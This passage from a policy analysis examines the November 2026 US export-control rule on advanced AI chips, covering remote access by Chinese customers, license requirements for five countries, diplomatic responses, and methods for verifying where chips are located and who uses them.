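The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data center in Malaysia opens with only Malaysian customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to Alibaba, whoever makes that change needs a license, even if they had no part in the original sale. The threshold applies to a single site or to several "linked" sites that share work as one system. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators without any of them reaching the threshold, though it would be hard to train one large model that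 way.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the new rule as narrowing the bureau's old position without entirely overturning it. The license still covers shipping or transferring the chips, but the customer's identity is now a reason to require one. BIS did not declare that renting out chips is an export.

Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This deadline presumably applies to Datasection if it still has Tencent as a customer. BIS plans to judge applications case by case, so some of these services may continue.

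Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of past arrangements of this kind "contestable". An operator that relied on BIS's published opinions from 2009 and 2014 would have good reason to contest them.

Japan, Malaysia and Portugal are in the same position under this part of the rule. BIS still judges companies by nationality, but here it considers the customer's nationality, and the countries of concern are those the controls have always targeted.

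### The list of five countries

The other main part of the November rule does single out host countries. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restored the older license requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, so these five countries join a longer list. Exporters no longer face even a formal license requirement for most buyers in Poland, India and Switzerland.

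Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as the exporter reports on the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Garekar expects the exemption to leave Amazon, Microsoft and Google free to import chips into Singapore while local companies wait for licenses.

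The Diffusion Rule had been less generous to American companies, since it limited how much of their computing power they could put in Tier 2 countries. The new exemption makes sense if American companies are easier to supervise. It also gives them a commercial advantage that a Singaporean company can't get, even with excellent security.

The listing also affects chip designers, because the rule gives those in places that need a license fewer ways to overcome BIS's presumption that their chips are meant for data centers. A Malaysian start-up could therefore have more trouble getting its own processor design made in Taiwan.

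It is unclear how BIS chose the five countries. BIS wrote in one part of the rule that they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and in another that the risk is "unacceptable", a much stronger claim. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country account of its evidence.

The smuggling cases supply a plausible reason for the four Southeast Asian countries, but Brazil appears in none of the six cases. According to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), the most likely explanation is a project at the northeastern port of Pecém, where TikTok, founded by the Chinese company ByteDance, plans to use a very large data center.

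If that is the reason, BIS imposed a license requirement on all of Brazil because of one prospective customer in one building, which is a roundabout approach. The new control on remote access already covers Chinese customers, but it exempts recommender systems, which TikTok would probably want to run in Brazil. The listing might add something only because of that exemption.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's new name for AI, attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write.

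A list that officials drew up after the Megaspeed affair will naturally match the countries where Megaspeed operated. The match is therefore weak evidence that the list will predict the next case, though none of this proves that the list is wrong.

### Trusted lists and distrusted lists

BIS listed 18 countries as trusted in January 2025 and five as newly distrusted in November 2026, and the burden of proof falls on different people under each list.

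| | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries named | 18 trusted partners | Five diversion risks, besides the older D groups |
| Position of a country BIS had no view on | Restricted | Unrestricted |
| General standard | Measures against diversion, plus a suitable "ecosystem" | Risk of diversion |
| Reasons for each country | None | None |
| American companies in a restricted country | Quota or approved status | Exempt, with monthly reports |
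| How BIS changes the list | Amend the regulations | Secretary of Commerce can designate more countries |
| Published route to a better position | None to Tier 1 | None in BIS's summary of the rule |

The Diffusion Rule restricted Portugal until it could persuade Washington that it belonged in the same tier as Spain, whereas the November rule requires nothing of Portugal unless American officials decide that it has become a problem. Governments find it very hard to prove that they are trustworthy in general, and BIS had not told them what would count as proof. It is more reasonable to ask the agency that wants a restriction to identify a risk first.

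The two kinds of list also differ in the harm their mistakes do. If BIS wrongly leaves a harmless country off a trusted list, companies there lose sales or wait for licenses, whereas China gets the chips if BIS wrongly leaves a risky country off a distrusted list. An official who thinks a single large leak would be a disaster could sensibly prefer the trusted list, even knowing that most of the countries it restricts are harmless.

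Smugglers also move to new countries, so a list of distrusted countries will usually lag behind them, as BIS found when it had to extend its controls beyond China in 2023. BIS tried to shorten the delay by letting the Secretary of Commerce add a country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. That is quick for export control, but adding a country doesn't recover chips that have already left for China.

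Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the new rule also has BIS watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". The possible consequences BIS listed include import restrictions, new license requirements, a lower place in the older country groups, and penalties for the companies involved. "Tolerate" is vague, but it at least concerns what a government does about smuggling.

Neither list comes with a good explanation of why a country is on it or how it could be removed. BIS explained who can add a country, but did not explain in its summary what Malaysia would have to do to be removed. It could have set a simple condition, such as two years of successful inspections or an agreement to share customs records. Without one, countries may stay on a distrusted list long after the smugglers have gone elsewhere, because officials have little to gain from removing a country and would be blamed if something then went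 wrong.

### How the five governments responded

On the day BIS released the rule, Singapore's ministries said they were studying it, talking to affected companies and looking for ways to give Singaporean companies "trusted access". By 18 November, the two governments had agreed to follow up on such arrangements, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). The phrase "trusted access" suggests that Singapore is asking for approval of particular companies, which may be easier to get than removal from the list. Helberg's remark that Washington wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres" fits this.

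Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November that Singapore did not want companies to use it to get around American controls, and that it would help the US government carry out checks. He added that Singapore was not there to enforce other countries' export controls, though it would ensure that businesses complied with them. It is unclear exactly how he distinguishes ensuring compliance from enforcement.

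Singapore's home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in the case involving Super Micro (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). This is only Singapore's account, but if it is accurate, Washington listed Singapore as a diversion risk while making it harder for Singapore to investigate diversion.

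Thailand's response was closest to what Washington presumably wanted. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared for the rule, didn't want to be a hub for moving these goods to China, and would look more closely at the companies involved, especially data centers. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the likely effects. Ang describes both responses.

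Malaysia had acted before the rule came out. On 13 November, its trade ministry said it was checking with customs officials whether any imported chips had left the country and, if so, whether that was legal. In Brazil, President Lula's government was assessing the effects of the US chip restrictions (Jornal de Brasília, *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*, 2026). The restrictions could affect a supercomputer that the federal government plans to buy and private data centers that a government incentive program is meant to attract (Queiroz, *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, 2026).

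These governments at least knew what the complaint was. Poland spent four months asking why it was in Tier 2, while Thailand had a response within a day, because commerce ministries know how to work on "diversion risk." Brazil is the exception, because more customs inspections won't help if the concern is Pecém.

The list did not prompt all of this activity. Malaysia's checks began before it, and Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in the year because the FBI had asked for help. That request about one company had already led to more action than the 2025 ranking did.

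### Checking the location of a chip

If trust is based on chips, sites and companies, someone has to be able to check them, and each kind of check provides different information.

A location check works because signals can't travel faster than light. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip replies with a code based on a secret key in its hardware, so that another chip can't answer for it. The response time gives the chip's maximum distance from the server. Light covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is no more than 200 kilometers away.

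For a server in Singapore, that circle includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia but no part of China. A chip in southern China, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply. One server isn't enough to determine which side of the Singapore–Malaysia border a chip is on, but the border with China matters most, and using several servers can narrow the area.

Sending these messages doesn't require the host government's permission, which is a large advantage over an inspection. But if a chip stops responding, it might be in China, broken, switched off, or disconnected from the internet for security reasons, and someone has to check in person.

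A location check also can't show who is using a chip. Every chip in the Osaka data center could pass while Tencent used all of them.

Nvidia will make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers, according to Radar Digital. Tracking would give Nvidia better information than it has had and make it harder for the company to argue that it didn't know about diversion. But Nvidia would be checking its own customers, so BIS would need access to the results.

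### Inspecting sites and customers

An inspection can establish whether chips are at their declared location. When Indonesian officials visited Megaspeed's subsidiary, they found unused server racks with no GPUs in them, which suggests that nobody had installed the chips there. This is strong evidence that something was wrong, but it doesn't show where the chips went. Full racks would have proved only that the chips were there that day.

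Inspections depend heavily on the host government. American officials have no right to enter a building in Jakarta or search its records, so they need either the owner's consent or the local police. Indonesia's willingness to carry out the raid mattered more than its place on any American list. The best remaining argument for judging countries at all is that a government that helps inspectors makes every company under it easier to trust. BIS could measure that help directly by comparing the number of inspections it requested with the number that took place.

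Of the three checks, only customer reporting deals with remote use. Under the November rule, chip exporters and data centers must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Garekar expects that every data center in Singapore will have to audit its clients for owners in China and the other embargoed countries.

Identifying a customer's owners and end users is harder than counting servers. A customer may belong to a holding company that belongs to a fund in a third country, and the operator sees only the documents that the customer provides. Company registers can help, but the host government decides what they contain and who can read them. A company can also rent chips in its own name and do the work for somebody else. BIS covered "indirect" access in the rule, but usage records rarely show who a model is ultimately for.

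The license requirement also depends on what the supplier knows. Under US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly likely, and a company can't escape the requirement by deliberately avoiding the facts. But prosecutors would still have to show that there were warning signs. Huang's defense is an example of how a supplier might argue the point. Gioino reports that a Republican senator is demanding Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told Nvidia.

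### Legislation on location checks and remote access

Members of Congress have tried to write some of these checks into law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have some form of location verification before export and exporters to tell BIS when they learn that a chip has been diverted. It would apply to chips going to trusted and distrusted countries alike.

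The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled technology. BIS has since regulated much of the same access through its existing power over shipments. But its main threat against a data center that already has its chips is to cut off future supplies, which will worry an operator that wants to expand much more than one that has all the chips it needs.
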